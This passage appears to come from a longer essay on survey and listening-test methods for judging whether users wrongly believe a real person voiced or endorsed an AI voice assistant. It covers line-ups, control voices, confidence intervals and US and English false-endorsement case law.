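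The experiment also shows that the other clips in a test affect how listeners judge a voice. Listeners labeled 81% of the human recordings as human, instead of 62%, when Lavan and colleagues mixed the same recordings with less convincing AI voices. Anyone testing a persona's voice on listeners therefore has to choose the comparison voices carefully.

### A blind voice line-up

Playing people the persona and asking, "Does this sound like David Greene?" is a flawed test of resemblance because the question is leading. Listeners who would never have thought of Greene now listen for him, and many will agree out of politeness. The question also doesn't show whether they would have agreed to other names. A finding that 60% of people say Sky sounds like Johansson means little if 60% would also have said it sounds like Anne Hathaway.

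A line-up avoids both problems by hiding the voice among similar ones, as police hide a suspect among similar people. To test NotebookLM's host, a researcher could recruit regular public radio listeners, asking them about a dozen programs so that Greene's doesn't stand out. Each listener would hear a short clip of Greene, without his name, and then six synthetic male voices, including the NotebookLM host's, reading a different text. The listener would say which of the six, if any, was the man in the first clip. A computer would randomize the order of the six voices so that nobody running the test could hint at the answer.

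If all the listeners guessed, and nobody answered "none of them", about 17 in 100 would pick the host. If 60 pick the host and the rest are spread over the other answers, the host has a distinctive likeness to Greene. If 30 pick the host and 28 pick one of the other voices, the likeness is one that many male broadcasters share.

The result depends on the five other voices. If they are much older than Greene or have different accents, listeners will pick the host by elimination. *Hearing people speak in different accents biases voice discrimination* found that accents can bias how people tell voices apart. The researcher could use speaker-recognition software to find real men who sound like Greene and, with their permission, clone their voices. All six voices should have the same sound quality, since listeners might otherwise choose the clearest.

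A second version tests memory, which is closer to what users rely on. Listeners hear only the persona and say whether they recognize the speaker. They then choose from a list of names with an "I don't know" option, similar to one Tang and Groh used. For Sky, the list should include Hathaway and Russell as well as Johansson. Both versions work best with people who haven't read about the dispute, and by now it would be hard to find many who know Johansson's voice but have never heard of Sky.

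The listeners should also know the real voice well. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones of their own voice and a friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. People who knew a voice tended to rate its clone about the same as the recording or lower on trustworthiness and attractiveness, while strangers tended to prefer the clone. A panel of strangers could miss flaws that Greene's regular audience would easily notice.

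### When resemblance and belief come apart

Even a clear line-up result shows only that listeners connect the persona with the person. To find out whether they think the person approved it, a researcher has to ask them in a survey.

A close resemblance often leads to no false belief. The simplest reason is that a user who doesn't know the real person's voice can't be misled by the likeness alone. Tang and Groh asked listeners to name the first speaker in each pair, always a real recording of a public figure. In 78% of trials, they chose a wrong name or "I don't know". Mira Murati told NPR that she didn't know what Johansson sounded like until people began comparing her with Sky.

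People who recognize a voice may still not treat the persona using it as the voice's owner. In *What Happens When a Virtual Character Speaks With the Cloned Voice*, Kuch, Withanage Don and colleagues (2026) showed 65 followers of two online content creators an animated character that spoke with a clone of their favorite creator's voice. Many noticed the similarity. They rated the character on eight traits, but only their extraversion rating was significantly closer to their rating of the creator than when the character had a stranger's voice. The character's stiff face may have weakened the effect, and the researchers did not ask followers whether they thought the creator had agreed to take part.

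Users can also wrongly believe that a real person is involved when the persona sounds little like that person. If a company called its assistant Scarlett and put Johansson's picture beside it, many users would assume that she had licensed her voice, even if the assistant sounded only vaguely like her. They could blame the difference on poor technology, since genuine voice clones often sound like someone else. A company could therefore pass every acoustic test and still mislead its users with a name and a photograph. Talk Radio misled people about Eddie Irvine without using any voice.

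## Designing a survey of what users believe

When researchers survey users on whether they think a real person took part in an AI product, small design choices can change the answers a great deal. Diamond, Kugler and Druckman (2025) advise American judges on those choices in *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, a chapter in the fourth edition of the federal courts' manual on scientific evidence. Their examples mostly concern brands, but with a few changes the advice also applies to voices.

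In a hypothetical dispute, a company sells a voice assistant called Tally, and some people think it sounds like Joan Kessler, a woman in her fifties who presents a morning news program on American public radio. Kessler opens every program with "Morning, early birds", and the company's post announcing Tally used the same phrase. The company has never had any dealings with Kessler.

### Whom to ask

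The survey should cover people who use Tally or might soon start. Kessler's lawyers would rather ask her listeners, who are much more likely to recognize her. Diamond and colleagues describe a similar mistake in a survey about running shoes, in which researchers questioned people at running events. Runners know more about shoe designs than most people who buy the shoes, so the results probably exaggerated how well buyers knew the design.

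Her listeners still matter, especially in England, where the judge in Rihanna's case focused on fans. If one Tally user in five listens to public radio, the researcher can recruit listeners as half the sample and report their answers separately. To calculate the overall figure, the researcher then has to give each listener's answers less weight, so that listeners again make up a fifth of the total.

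Screening questions can easily reveal what the survey is about. Anyone asked "Do you listen to Joan Kessler?" will have her in mind when the voice starts. Asking people to tick the programs and apps they use from a long list is safer. The list can include an app that doesn't exist, to catch people who tick everything. Participants should not know who is paying for the survey or why.

Most researchers now recruit from online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys for payment. A panel isn't a random sample, so it is unreliable for estimating what percentage of all Tally users believe something. It is much better for comparing two randomly assigned groups, which is this survey's main purpose.

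### Eveready and Squirt

American trademark lawyers mostly use two survey formats, each named after a brand in an early case.

Union Carbide made Eveready batteries, and in 1969 another company began importing lamps and small bulbs labeled Ever-Ready. Union Carbide's expert showed people a lamp and asked, "Who do you think puts out the lamp shown here?" He then asked why they thought so and what else the same company put out. Only 0.6% named Union Carbide, but 54.6% said that whoever put out the lamp also made batteries, according to a history of these surveys by Jerre Swann, a retired trademark lawyer, in The Trademark Reporter (2023). The trial judge rejected the survey, but in 1976 an appeals court disagreed, accepting that people could connect the lamp with the battery maker without knowing the maker's name. Similarly, someone who says that Tally is "the woman who does the morning news"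 has identified Kessler if the description fits nobody else.

The original survey had faults that a researcher shouldn't copy. Swann thinks the Ever-Ready label alone made many people think of batteries when they had to think of other products, and the expert had no comparison group to show how many. The version about bulbs also asked people what advertising they had seen. Because the importer hadn't advertised, people could only remember Union Carbide's ads. Asking Tally's respondents whether they had heard the voice on the radio would similarly push them toward Kessler.

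The Squirt format shows respondents both of the disputed products. It comes from a lawsuit that the maker of Squirt, a grapefruit soda, brought against Seven-Up over a drink called Quirst. People in Chicago heard radio advertisements for both, then said whether the drinks were "put out by the same company or by different companies". Researchers now usually add several other products so that the disputed pair doesn't stand out. The format suits a little-known brand that shoppers see at about the same time as its imitator.

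An Eveready survey usually suits a famous person better, because users already remember that person and don't hear a clip of the voice before they open the app. A Squirt survey would play Kessler's voice and then Tally's, so every respondent would know what Kessler sounds like and would be listening for a likeness. Their answers would mostly show whether the voices sound alike, which a blind voice line-up measures better.

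### A person whom only some users know

An Eveready survey can only detect a belief about Kessler among people who already know of her. Some lawyers have argued that it therefore works only for names so famous that they come to mind as soon as somebody mentions the type of product. Hal Poret, who designs trademark surveys, published a test of this in The Trademark Reporter (2019). When he asked 300 soda buyers to list every brand they could think of, 6.3% mentioned Fanta. He then told 200 juice buyers about a juice called Fanta, and 56% connected it with the soda. Only 3% of cereal buyers listed Kix, but 25% of snack-bar buyers connected a bar called Kixx with the cereal.

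Poret used no control groups, so these percentages may overstate confusion, but they show that people recognize far more names than they can list. Voices are harder to identify than names. Tang and Groh found that most of their listeners failed to identify public figures from real recordings. An Eveready survey about a voice may therefore miss people who find it familiar but can't say why.

A low result can be accurate, though. If hardly any Tally users have heard of Kessler, hardly any will believe she is involved, and the survey should show that. Poret makes an exception for products that people meet close together. A podcast app might list Kessler's program beside news summaries read by Tally, and a user who first discovered her there could assume that she reads the summaries too. A Squirt survey would be fair in that case if it played both voices among several others.

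Otherwise the researcher should keep the Eveready format, survey all kinds of users and report two figures, one for everyone and one for Kessler's listeners. Swann objects to relying on the second figure alone, because if 10% of consumers know a brand and 10% of those are confused, only 1% of all consumers are confused. He is right that the smaller group doesn't represent the whole market. But a court should at least know who the confused users are, because if an assistant has a hundred million users, 1% of them is a million people.

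To find out how many users know Kessler's voice, the researcher should ask a separate sample. Asking the main sample beforehand would alert them, and their answers afterward would be unreliable because they would have just heard an imitation.

### What respondents hear

Respondents should encounter Tally the way users do. In the Squirt case, people in Phoenix heard only the two names, and Seven-Up objected that shoppers choose soft drinks by looking at them. Swann thinks this flaw alone should have been enough to reject the survey.

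For Tally, respondents should see the app's normal screen, including the voice's name and any notice that it is an AI, while they hear the voice answer an ordinary request, such as how to get a wine stain out of a carpet. The voice shouldn't read the news unless people mainly use it for that, because a news bulletin makes people think of newsreaders.

Experts disagree about whether respondents should have the product available while they answer. Tally's users hear the voice every day, so respondents should be able to replay the clip. One replay is probably enough, since someone who plays it five times is studying it more closely than most users would. Playing a spoken word at the start and asking respondents to type it would help confirm that their sound is on.

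### The questionnaire

The survey should tell people that there are no right answers and that they shouldn't guess. It can then ask:

1. Whose voice, if anyone's, do you think you heard? (A text box, "no particular person" or "don't know")
2. What makes you say that? (A text box)
3. Do you think anyone gave the company permission to use this voice, do you think no one did, or don't you know? If someone did, who?
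4. What makes you say that?
5. Do you think anyone outside the company has approved or endorsed Tally, do you think no one has, or don't you know? If someone has, who?
6. What makes you say that?
7. Does this voice remind you of anyone, does it not, or don't you know? If it does, whom?

Each question has its own page, and respondents can't go back to change an answer.

Question 1 includes the words "if anyone's" because "Whose voice is this?" would imply that the voice belongs to somebody respondents should be able to name. Diamond and colleagues give the example of a survey that asked which company or store put out a shirt, which implied that the answer was a company or a store.

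Questions 3 and 5 are separate because the difference between licensing a voice and endorsing the product could decide a passing off claim. In both questions, only answers that point to Kessler should count as confusion, since "yes, some actress" is a sensible answer.

Question 3 also asks whether anyone *gave* permission, because asking whether the company *had to* get it may only reveal what people think the law is. Judges in New York have disagreed about the "had to" wording, but Swann reports that most courts now reject it. Even with the safer wording, some people who recognize Kessler will say she agreed simply because they assume the law requires her permission, and Swann admits he doesn't know how to design a control for that assumption.

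Question 7 asks only about resemblance, and the answers could help Kessler with a right of publicity claim in California. It comes last because asking it earlier would prompt respondents to look for a likeness before they had said what they believed.

### Guessing, and asking why

People like to be helpful, and many will answer a question they have never thought about. There are three ways to handle this:

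- Offer no way out, in which case some of the answers will be guesses.
- Ask first whether people have an opinion, and put the real question only to those who say yes. This discourages some people who do have one, perhaps because they expect harder questions to follow.
- Include "don't know" among the answers, as the Tally survey does.

Offering an explicit "don't know" is a compromise. According to Diamond and colleagues, it commonly increases the share of people who choose that answer by 20% to 25%, while the balance among the other answers stays about the same. Kessler's lawyers might prefer to leave the option out, and the company's lawyers might prefer the opinion question, so a judge should ask either side's expert to justify the choice.

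Open questions also reduce guessing, because people have to come up with Kessler's name themselves. But they miss some real beliefs. In one survey, 62% of people chose "to think for themselves" from a list of the most important things for children to learn, but only 5% gave that answer when there was no list. Open questions will therefore tend to understate how many people would agree, if asked, that Kessler was involved.

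The "what makes you say that?" questions are of limited use. In an article printed alongside Swann's, the trademark lawyer Charles Henn argues that the answers can't show what caused a belief. He cites psychological research from 1977 onward, which found that people often can't tell what influenced them and give a plausible reason instead. For example, a respondent who says "it sounds just like her" may have been reacting to the launch post.

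The answers are still worth collecting because they expose people who typed nonsense and can clear up an ambiguous reply, such as "Joan" with no surname. But researchers should not use them to reclassify people, as the court did in the Squirt case. In Phoenix, 61 of 476 respondents said that one company made both drinks. The court nearly doubled that number by adding 53 who had said the companies were different but whose explanations sounded confused to it.

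### A leading version

Kessler's lawyers might prefer one short question: "Did the company get Joan Kessler's permission to use her voice? Yes or no?"

This question has the same fault as asking people whether NotebookLM's host sounds like David Greene, because it gives them the name. It also assumes that the voice is Kessler's and offers no "don't know" option. Diamond and colleagues report that people's tendency to agree with any statement in a question has inflated results by about 10% across a number of studies. In a dispute between Universal and Nintendo, an American appeals court objected to a similar survey question, which asked whether the people behind the *King Kong* films had approved the video game *Donkey Kong*, because the court thought the wording suggested the answer.

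A control group partly corrects for a leading question, because people who agree with everything will turn up equally in both groups. But it can't fully correct for a question that names Kessler. People who heard Tally will compare the voice with their memory of her and notice a likeness, while people who heard an ordinary voice will make the same comparison and find none. The difference between the groups will then include people who would never have thought of Kessler if the researcher hadn't mentioned her.

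### Choosing the control voice

Some respondents would name Kessler whichever voice they heard, because she is one of the few women on the radio they can name. The researcher therefore needs a control group that hears a different voice. Subtracting the percentage who name Kessler in the control group from the percentage who name her in the test group gives the net confusion.

Diamond and colleagues recommend a control that shares as much as possible with the disputed product except the disputed feature. In a case about Bruce Lee T-shirts, an expert used a shirt with the same design but replaced the pictures of Lee with pictures of another Asian man in a martial arts costume. The expert also removed "Bruce L." from the tag and the Chinese writing from the front.

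Tally's control voice should read the same script in the same app, with the same sound quality. It should belong to an American woman in her fifties with Kessler's accent and sound just as pleasant and natural. Kessler can't stop a company from using a voice just because it has those qualities. Her complaint is about other features of her voice, such as its timbre, its rhythm and the way she lingers on the last word of a sentence.

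Suppose 30% of the test group say that the voice is Kessler's or that she approved its use. The net figure then depends heavily on the control, as these invented results show:

| Control voice | Control group naming Kessler | Net confusion |
|---|---|---|
| American woman of Kessler's age and accent, with no special likeness | 8% | 22 points |
| Another voice with Kessler's timbre and rhythm | 21% | 9 points |
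| Young British man | 1% | 29 points |

The second control hides confusion because it causes the same mistake as Tally. A survey in a dispute over the dripping red wax seal on Maker's Mark whiskey had this problem. Its control was a red wax seal without drips, which might have confused people too.

Using the British man's voice as the control inflates the result. Nobody guesses that he is Kessler, so the survey wrongly counts the 7% who would name her on hearing any American woman of her age as people misled by the imitation. A flat, robotic voice would have a similar effect, because people wouldn't think of a human at all. In a case about a checkerboard pattern on shoes, a judge criticized an expert whose control shoe lacked the pattern but also differed in several other important ways.

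To find a good control, the researcher could generate a dozen voices that fit the description and play them to a small group first. Speaker-recognition software can help rule out close matches, but it largely ignores rhythm, so people need to listen as well. The researcher should drop any voice that many listeners take for Kessler, but not one that only a few do, because the control is supposed to catch stray guesses.

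Two or three control voices, each with its own group, would be better still. If the groups give similar results, neither side can object much to the choice of voices. Tally's own voice with a disclaimer added would not be a suitable control, because that would test the effect of the disclaimer.

### Adding the launch post

So far the survey tests only the voice. The company also used Kessler's catchphrase, and a survey that changed the voice and the post together couldn't show which misled people. The maker of Kind snack bars had this problem when it sued a rival over packaging with six disputed features. The control package in its survey had none of the six, so the survey couldn't show whether the confusion came from the whole design or from one or two features that any company may use.

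The solution is to vary the voice and the post separately. A computer assigns each respondent to one of four groups, who see either the real post or a plain announcement of the same length and then hear either Tally or the control voice. The share of each group who think Kessler was involved might be:

| | Plain announcement | "Morning, early birds" |
|---|---|---|
| Control voice | 6% | 10% |
| Tally's voice | 14% | 34% |

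Here the voice alone adds 8 points and the post alone adds 4. Together they add 28, far more than the sum of their separate effects. This would be strong evidence for Kessler in England, where Lord Justice Underhill relied on a similar combination in Rihanna's case. If the post added nothing, the company could call its marketing harmless and argue only about the voice.

A similar survey about Sky would have shown some people Sam Altman's "her" post and others an ordinary announcement. It might have settled whether the post suggested that Scarlett Johansson had agreed to take part, if someone had run it before the dispute was in the news.

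The design needs about twice as many respondents and shows the post to half of them. If only one in ten Tally users saw the post, the 34% applies only to that tenth. The company's figures on how many people saw the post therefore matter as much as the survey.

### English courts

An American claimant who can afford a survey takes a risk by not running one, because the court in the Princess Diana case said that failing to do so could suggest the results would have been unfavorable. In England, Kessler would need the judge's permission to use a survey.

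English judges have distrusted surveys at least since *Imperial Group v Philip Morris*, a passing off case reported in 1984. Imperial sold John Player Special cigarettes in black packets and sued over the black packets of a rival brand, Raffles. Mr Justice Whitford set out guidelines that courts still use. The researcher must interview a relevant cross-section of the public, in large enough numbers for the result to be statistically meaningful. The party relying on the survey must disclose every survey it carried out, all the answers, and the instructions to interviewers. Interviewers must record people's exact words. The questions must not lead people or prompt them to speculate about something they would never otherwise have considered.

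Question 3 could conflict with the rule on speculation, because hardly anyone who asks an assistant about a wine stain wonders who gave permission for its voice. Kessler could answer that the control group speculates just as much, so idle guesses cancel out. But Whitford's guidelines don't mention control groups, and a judge might give more weight to what people said about whose voice it was.

*Interflora v Marks and Spencer* made surveys harder to use as evidence. Marks and Spencer had paid Google to show its flower advertisements to people who searched for "Interflora", and Interflora wanted to call witnesses it had found through surveys. In 2012 the Court of Appeal refused. Lord Justice Lewison said that judges should admit such evidence only if it is likely to be of real value and worth its cost. A party may run a small pilot at its own expense, but it needs permission to run a full survey.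 To get permission, it has to show the judge the pilot's results, explain how the full survey will follow Whitford's guidelines, and say what it will cost.

Lewison's main reason was that judges buy ordinary goods and services too, and can usually decide for themselves how a consumer would react. Trademark law also uses an imaginary average consumer, whose reaction a judge can't determine by counting how many real people react a certain way. And surveys had often cost a lot of money and taken up days of argument while giving the judge very little useful information.

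Kessler can reasonably answer the first two points. A judge who has never heard her program can't tell from experience whether Tally sounds like her, and may not know how many users expect AI voices to be licensed. Passing off, unlike the trademark claim in *Interflora*, depends on whether a substantial number of real people would be deceived, and a survey can help estimate that number. The objection about cost is harder to answer, especially for a design with four groups. Her best option is a pilot with perhaps fifty people, using the same questions and a proper control. She should plan it carefully, because if it goes badly she can't quietly run another and show the judge only the better one.

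## Reading the survey's numbers

Suppose the researcher has run the survey about Tally and Joan Kessler, with 400 people in each of the four groups. The table shows invented results for the share of each group who wrongly believe that Kessler supplied the voice, allowed the company to use it or approved of the product.

| Announcement | Tally's voice | Control voice | Net confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
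| "Morning, early birds" | 31% | 12% | 19 points |
| Plain | 17% | 9% | 8 points |

### The margin of error

Another 400 people would have given slightly different answers, so the researcher should report a range as well as a single figure. For each group, she multiplies the share who hold the belief by the share who don't, and divides by the number of people. She adds the two results and takes the square root, which gives the standard error. For the people who saw Kessler's catchphrase, that is:

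√(0.31 × 0.69/400 + 0.12 × 0.88/400) ≈ 0.028

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 5.5 points, so the 95% interval for net confusion runs from about 13.5 to 24.5 points. If she repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true figure. For the plain announcement, the same calculation gives net confusion of 8 points, with an interval of about 3 to 13. Neither interval includes zero, so the voice probably misleads some people even without the catchphrase.

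The catchphrase raises the voice's effect from 8 points to 19, an increase of 11. This figure is less certain than either of the others because it combines the errors of all four groups:

√(0.0283² + 0.0236²) ≈ 0.037

The margin is now about 7 points, and the interval runs from about 4 to 18. The researcher can be fairly confident that the marketing made the voice more misleading, but she can't tell whether the effect was small or large. With only 100 people per group, the margins would double, and the interval for the marketing's effect would run from about -3 to 25. The company could then argue that its announcement had done nothing.

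Among people who heard the control voice, the catchphrase raised the figure only from 9% to 12%, which could easily be chance. The catchphrase apparently has most of its effect on people who also hear a voice like Kessler's.

If only one user in ten saw the catchphrase, net confusion across all users would be 0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 8, or about 9 points.

The interval accounts only for chance differences in who ended up in each group. If the control voice is badly chosen, or the online panel is unlike Tally's users, a larger survey would narrow the interval but not correct the bias.

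### Which answers count as confusion

The 31% and 12% depend on how the researcher classifies what people said. Here is how the answers might break down among those who saw the catchphrase, with each person counted once:

| Answer | Tally's voice | Control voice | Counts as confusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is her" | 22% | 7% | Yes |
| "She must have agreed", from people who didn't say it was her | 9% | 5% | Usually |
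| "It sounds like her", and nothing more | 13% | 5% | No |
| Anything else | 56% | 83% | No |

Someone who says only that Tally sounds like Kessler has noticed a resemblance and may well be right. Counting these people as confused would raise net confusion from 19 points to 27.

A respondent who answers "It is her" holds a false belief, but the researcher should check what else they said. Someone who writes "It's her, they cloned her without asking" is wrong about where the voice came from but doesn't think Kessler approved, so the answer is poor evidence of false endorsement.

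A respondent who says "She must have agreed" is mistaken about whether Kessler gave her approval, and the Lanham Act covers that kind of mistake. In England, the answer may not be enough if the respondent thinks only that Kessler took a fee. The respondent may also be guessing about the law rather than stating a belief about Kessler, and American judges disagree about whether such guesses count.

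If a survey reports its categories separately, a judge who rejects one can still use the rest. A single combined figure is easier to attack. In a 2002 dispute involving the telephone company U.S. West, the board that hears American trademark disputes gave no weight to a survey that reported 22.9% confusion, because the survey counted people as confused if they gave a "wrong" answer to even one of several suggestive questions.

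### How much confusion is enough

No American court has set a percentage that proves confusion. Trademark lawyers often treat figures above about 25% as solid evidence and figures below 10% as a sign that confusion is unlikely, but judges have departed from this in both directions:

| Dispute | Share counted as confused | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Beefeater gin and a Beefeater restaurant (1976) | 15% | Refused to call the figure small |
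| Mutual of Omaha, an insurer, and "Mutant of Omaha" T-shirts (1987) | About 10% | Upheld a finding of likely confusion |
| Miracle Whip and Yogowhip, two salad dressings (1983) | 7.6% | Counted the figure against the claimant |
| Ginger Rogers and the film *Ginger and Fred* (1989) | About 14% | Held that artistic freedom outweighed any confusion |

There is no fixed threshold partly because the percentages aren't comparable. Many older surveys had no control group, so their figures include people who were guessing. Jerre Swann's chapter in *Trademark and Deceptive Advertising Surveys* (Diamond and Swann, 2012) mentions a Squirt survey in which 80% of the test group and 80% of the control group gave answers that suggested confusion, which makes the net figure zero.

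A survey is also only one piece of evidence, and it bears mainly on one of the Ninth Circuit's eight factors for celebrity confusion. A judge who thinks the company meant to mislead people may accept a lower percentage than a judge who thinks it acted innocently.

Judges don't always explain how much a survey influenced them. Swann searched ten years of decisions and found only 26 in which an Eveready survey openly affected the result, and seven in which a Squirt survey did. He suspects that judges understate their reliance on surveys because they fear that an appeals court will reverse a decision based on evidence the other side's expert has attacked. Brown, Brison and Batista (2019), in *An Empirical Examination of Consumer Survey Use in Trademark Litigation*, studied 843 federal cases from 2007 to 2017 and found that the parties used surveys less often than earlier research recommends.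 They also describe the courts as inconsistent, with some holding the lack of a survey against the claimant and others holding it against the defendant.

In a comment on *Sinatro v. Barilla*, a September 2026 decision from California, Tushnet notes that a company can be liable under the Lanham Act for deceiving a substantial number of reasonable consumers, even if they are well under half. She was writing about false advertising, but the point should help Kessler too.

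Her 19 points would probably be useful evidence in an American court, especially alongside the catchphrase. The 8 points for the plain announcement would be much weaker. The true figure might be as low as 3, and Kessler would need strong evidence on the other factors.

English judges don't use a percentage either. In Eddie Irvine's case, Mr Justice Laddie asked whether a "not insignificant" section of Irvine's market would receive the false message. That test sounds easier to satisfy than the American rule of thumb, but it covers only people the judge thinks the product would mislead. A judge who doubts the survey won't be persuaded just because 8% of a popular assistant's users is a lot of people.

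The words "his market" also matter. Suppose public radio listeners make up a fifth of Tally's users. Among them, 67% of the test group and 20% of the control group hold the false belief, a net 47 points. Among other users, the figures are 22% and 10%, a net 12 points. The net figure for all users is still 19 points (0.2 × 47 + 0.8 × 12), but Kessler could tell an English judge that Tally misleads nearly half of the people who matter most to her career.

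### Tom Cruise and the photo booths

The highest net figure in the celebrity cases discussed here comes from *Kis v. Foto Fantasy*, a 2001 dispute between two owners of photo booths in American shopping malls. Foto Fantasy's booths could turn a photograph into a sketch, and displayed sample sketches of Tom Cruise and Marilyn Monroe on the outside. Cruise didn't sue, but the rival owner did, arguing that the sketches won customers by suggesting an endorsement.

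The rival's expert, Daniel Howard, spent three days watching who used one of the booths. He then asked 30 people what they would understand by "endorsed or approved". All of them agreed it would mean that Cruise liked the booth or thought it did good work, and about 87% agreed it would mean he was probably getting money from it. Asking what the phrase means is a step worth copying, since a survey about endorsement is hard to interpret without knowing what respondents mean by the word.

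For the main survey, Howard chose 224 shoppers at a Dallas mall to match the booth's customers and randomly divided them into two groups of 112. Everyone received an envelope of materials about the booth, but only the test group's included the Cruise sketch. In the test group, 56.3% thought it likely or very likely that Cruise endorsed or approved of the booth, compared with 7.1% in the control group. The difference is 49.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39 to 60.

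Foto Fantasy asked Judge Lynn to exclude the survey. It argued that Howard had questioned the wrong people, asked leading questions, shown them pictures instead of a real booth and told them whose face was in the sketch. Lynn admitted the survey because she thought the control group dealt with any suggestion in the questions, and that the other criticisms affected how much weight the survey deserved. She did not rule on whether the sketches were a false endorsement.

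The 49 points probably overstate the problem. Howard told people that the sketch was of Cruise, so, as Lynn recognized, the result covers only customers who would have known it was him. The equivalent in a voice survey would be telling respondents that they were about to hear Kessler. The control group also saw no picture of Cruise, so it couldn't show how many people think a company needs permission to display any celebrity's face.

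### Tiger Woods and the painting

Tiger Woods's licensing company lost its lawsuit despite a higher raw figure. The artist Rick Rush had painted Woods's victory at the 1997 Masters golf tournament, and a publisher sold prints at $100 and $700. The company's researchers handed people a print and asked, in a single question, whether they believed that Woods was affiliated or connected with it, or had approved or sponsored it. Of those asked, 62% said yes, 11% said no and 27% said they didn't know. The company's expert called this one of the highest levels of confusion his firm had recorded.

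In the Sixth Circuit's *ETW Corp. v. Jireh Publishing, Inc.* (2003), Judge Graham pointed out that the survey didn't define "affiliation" or "connection". Woods appears in the painting three times, so some respondents may have counted that as a connection. The survey had no control questions, and respondents didn't see the packaging, which featured Rush prominently and didn't suggest that Woods had approved the print.

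Graham held that even if the survey was valid, the public interest in artistic expression outweighed the risk that some people would wrongly connect Woods with the print, so these flaws didn't decide the case. Judge Clay dissented, contrasting the 62% with the 14% in the Ginger Rogers case, and would have let a jury decide. He was right that the two results are far apart, but the survey question combined four ideas, so the 62% can't show how many people held the relevant one.

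An AI company that presents its assistant as an ordinary product would find it hard to use Graham's free-speech reasoning, but his criticisms of the question apply to any survey. "Is Joan Kessler connected with this voice?" would have the same fault, because a person who thinks Tally sounds like her could fairly say yes.

### Models in strip-club advertisements

Models have repeatedly sued strip clubs for using their photographs in advertisements without permission. In one such case, *Gibson v. BTS North, Inc*, described by Tushnet (2018), a survey found that 94% of respondents thought the models had agreed to appear in the advertising and 91% thought they had agreed to promote the club. Almost anyone would assume that a woman in a professional advertisement had agreed to be in it, so such high figures are unsurprising.

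Courts have reacted to these surveys in different ways. In a 2019 Florida case about a club's use of models' pictures, the judge admitted a survey but held that it didn't prove deception, because it had no control group and the respondents weren't the club's customers. Tushnet (2019), in *Edmondson v. 2001 Live, Inc*, adds that 90% of respondents said pictures with models made them more likely to consider going. The judge still found too little evidence that any false belief mattered to customers. Pictures of attractive women may draw people to a club whether or not they think the women endorse it.

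Another court excluded a survey of 812 strip-club customers, almost half of whom felt they had seen the models' pictures before. Tushnet (2021), in *Models’ false endorsement claims fail for want of recognition, bad survey*, recounts that the expert cut off much of the models' faces when removing their names from the top of the pictures. Recognition was about the same for all eight models, which would be odd if people were really recognizing them. A Colorado court excluded a survey by the same expert in March 2021. The TMCA's *Scantily Clad Survey Gets Bounced Out in Strip Club Scuffle* says that survey used the wrong pictures, had no control and asked misguided questions.

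In the more recent *Johnson v. J.P. Parking, Inc*, eight models sued an Iowa club over sixteen Facebook posts. Their expert, Thomas Maronick, surveyed Iowans who had been to a strip club, or considered going, in the previous three years. According to the models, a majority thought some or all of the women had agreed to endorse the club. Maronick had no separate control group, but he included pictures of two women who did dance there to see whether people would treat the models and the dancers the same way.

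The judge admitted the survey but said Maronick shouldn't testify about what had caused the beliefs. The judge also saw nothing in the record to suggest a cause other than the posts, which is too generous to the models. The posts may be the only place where people saw these women, but people also tend to assume that everyone in an advertisement has agreed to appear in it. That assumption is another cause of the beliefs, and a control group would have measured its effect. The two dancers can't serve as a control group because the club really had employed them.

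A survey with a control group can still be unreliable if it is leading. In 2025 the entrepreneur Alex Hormozi sought an injunction against a seller of nose strips that he accused of using his likeness on its packaging. His expert's survey showed the picture from the packaging beside photographs of him. According to Compass Lexecon (2025), which employed the defence's expert, the judge criticized this arrangement as leading and unlike the way people shop, and refused the injunction.

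### Bob Marley and assumed permission

The Bob Marley case produced the clearest judicial disagreement about people who assume that somebody gave permission. Interviewers in shopping malls showed 509 people a T-shirt and asked who had given permission or approval for it. The test group saw one of the defendants' shirts with Marley's picture, and the control group saw a shirt picturing an unknown Black man with dreadlocks. In the test group, 37% said Marley, the person on the shirt, or his heirs, estate or agents, compared with 20% who gave the equivalent answer in the control group. The net figure is 17 points, with an interval of roughly 9 to 25 if the groups were about the same size.

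When the interviewers asked people to explain their answers about who had given permission, many said that the law required permission. In the Ninth Circuit's *Fifty-Six Hope Road Music v. A.V.E.L.A.* (2015), the majority declined to entangle itself in "lay legal opinion". It held that the answers showed some actual confusion, whatever people's reasons for them, and that the jury could rely on the answers together with the other evidence.

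Judge Christen agreed with the result but would have given the survey no weight. She thought it showed only that people recognized Marley and believed the law protected him. She cited another survey in which 91.2% of respondents agreed that no product can carry a famous person's name without permission. If that belief counts as confusion, almost any product with a recognizable celebrity on it will count as confusing.

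The objection is that the reasoning is circular. People wrongly think the law requires a company to get permission, so they assume the company has it. A court then treats their assumption as confusion and makes permission a legal requirement.

This is a good objection to the Marley survey, but it is weaker against a sound-alike. The man on the shirt really was Marley, so buyers could be wrong only about permission. A person who hears a sound-alike and reasons, "That's Joan Kessler, so they must have asked her", is wrong about whose voice it is. The company's product caused that mistake, and it would still be a mistake even if the person knew nothing about the law.

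The objection applies more strongly to people who think Tally merely sounds like Kessler and infer that she must have agreed. The cautious approach is to report the result without them. In the invented breakdown, that leaves 22% of the test group and 7% of the control group, a difference of 15 points with an interval of about 10 to 20. Kessler's case would be weaker than with 19 points but still viable.

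The choice of control also affects how much assumed permission remains in the net figure. In the Marley survey, the control count included people who said the unknown man had given permission, so subtracting it removed some of the general assumption that anyone pictured on a shirt must have agreed. Howard's survey removed none of it, because his control group saw no picture of Cruise. For Tally, the researcher could ask everyone whether the speaker, whoever it was, had agreed, and report those answers separately from the ones that name Kessler.

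Swann is less troubled by this. He thinks people know that using someone else's property generally requires permission, and that they answer by judging how similar the two things are. People are often right about the law on voices. Several states require a company to get permission before using a person's voice to sell something, but an actress who naturally sounds like Kessler doesn't need Kessler's permission to speak.

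Christen's solution was to require some evidence that confusion could affect what people buy when a celebrity's image is the only sign of sponsorship. Kugler notes that several prominent scholars have proposed a similar requirement for sponsorship cases generally. English law is close to this too. In Rihanna's case, Lord Justice Kitchin said that a misrepresentation has to affect whether people buy the goods.

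The researcher could test this with people who haven't taken the main survey. She would tell half of them that Kessler recorded and approved the voice, and the other half that an unknown actress recorded it. Everyone would then choose between Tally and a rival assistant. If 40% chose Tally in both halves, Kessler's supposed approval would make no difference to customers. If 55% chose Tally in the half told about Kessler and 40% in the other, the company would have gained from the false belief.

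### Simulated respondents

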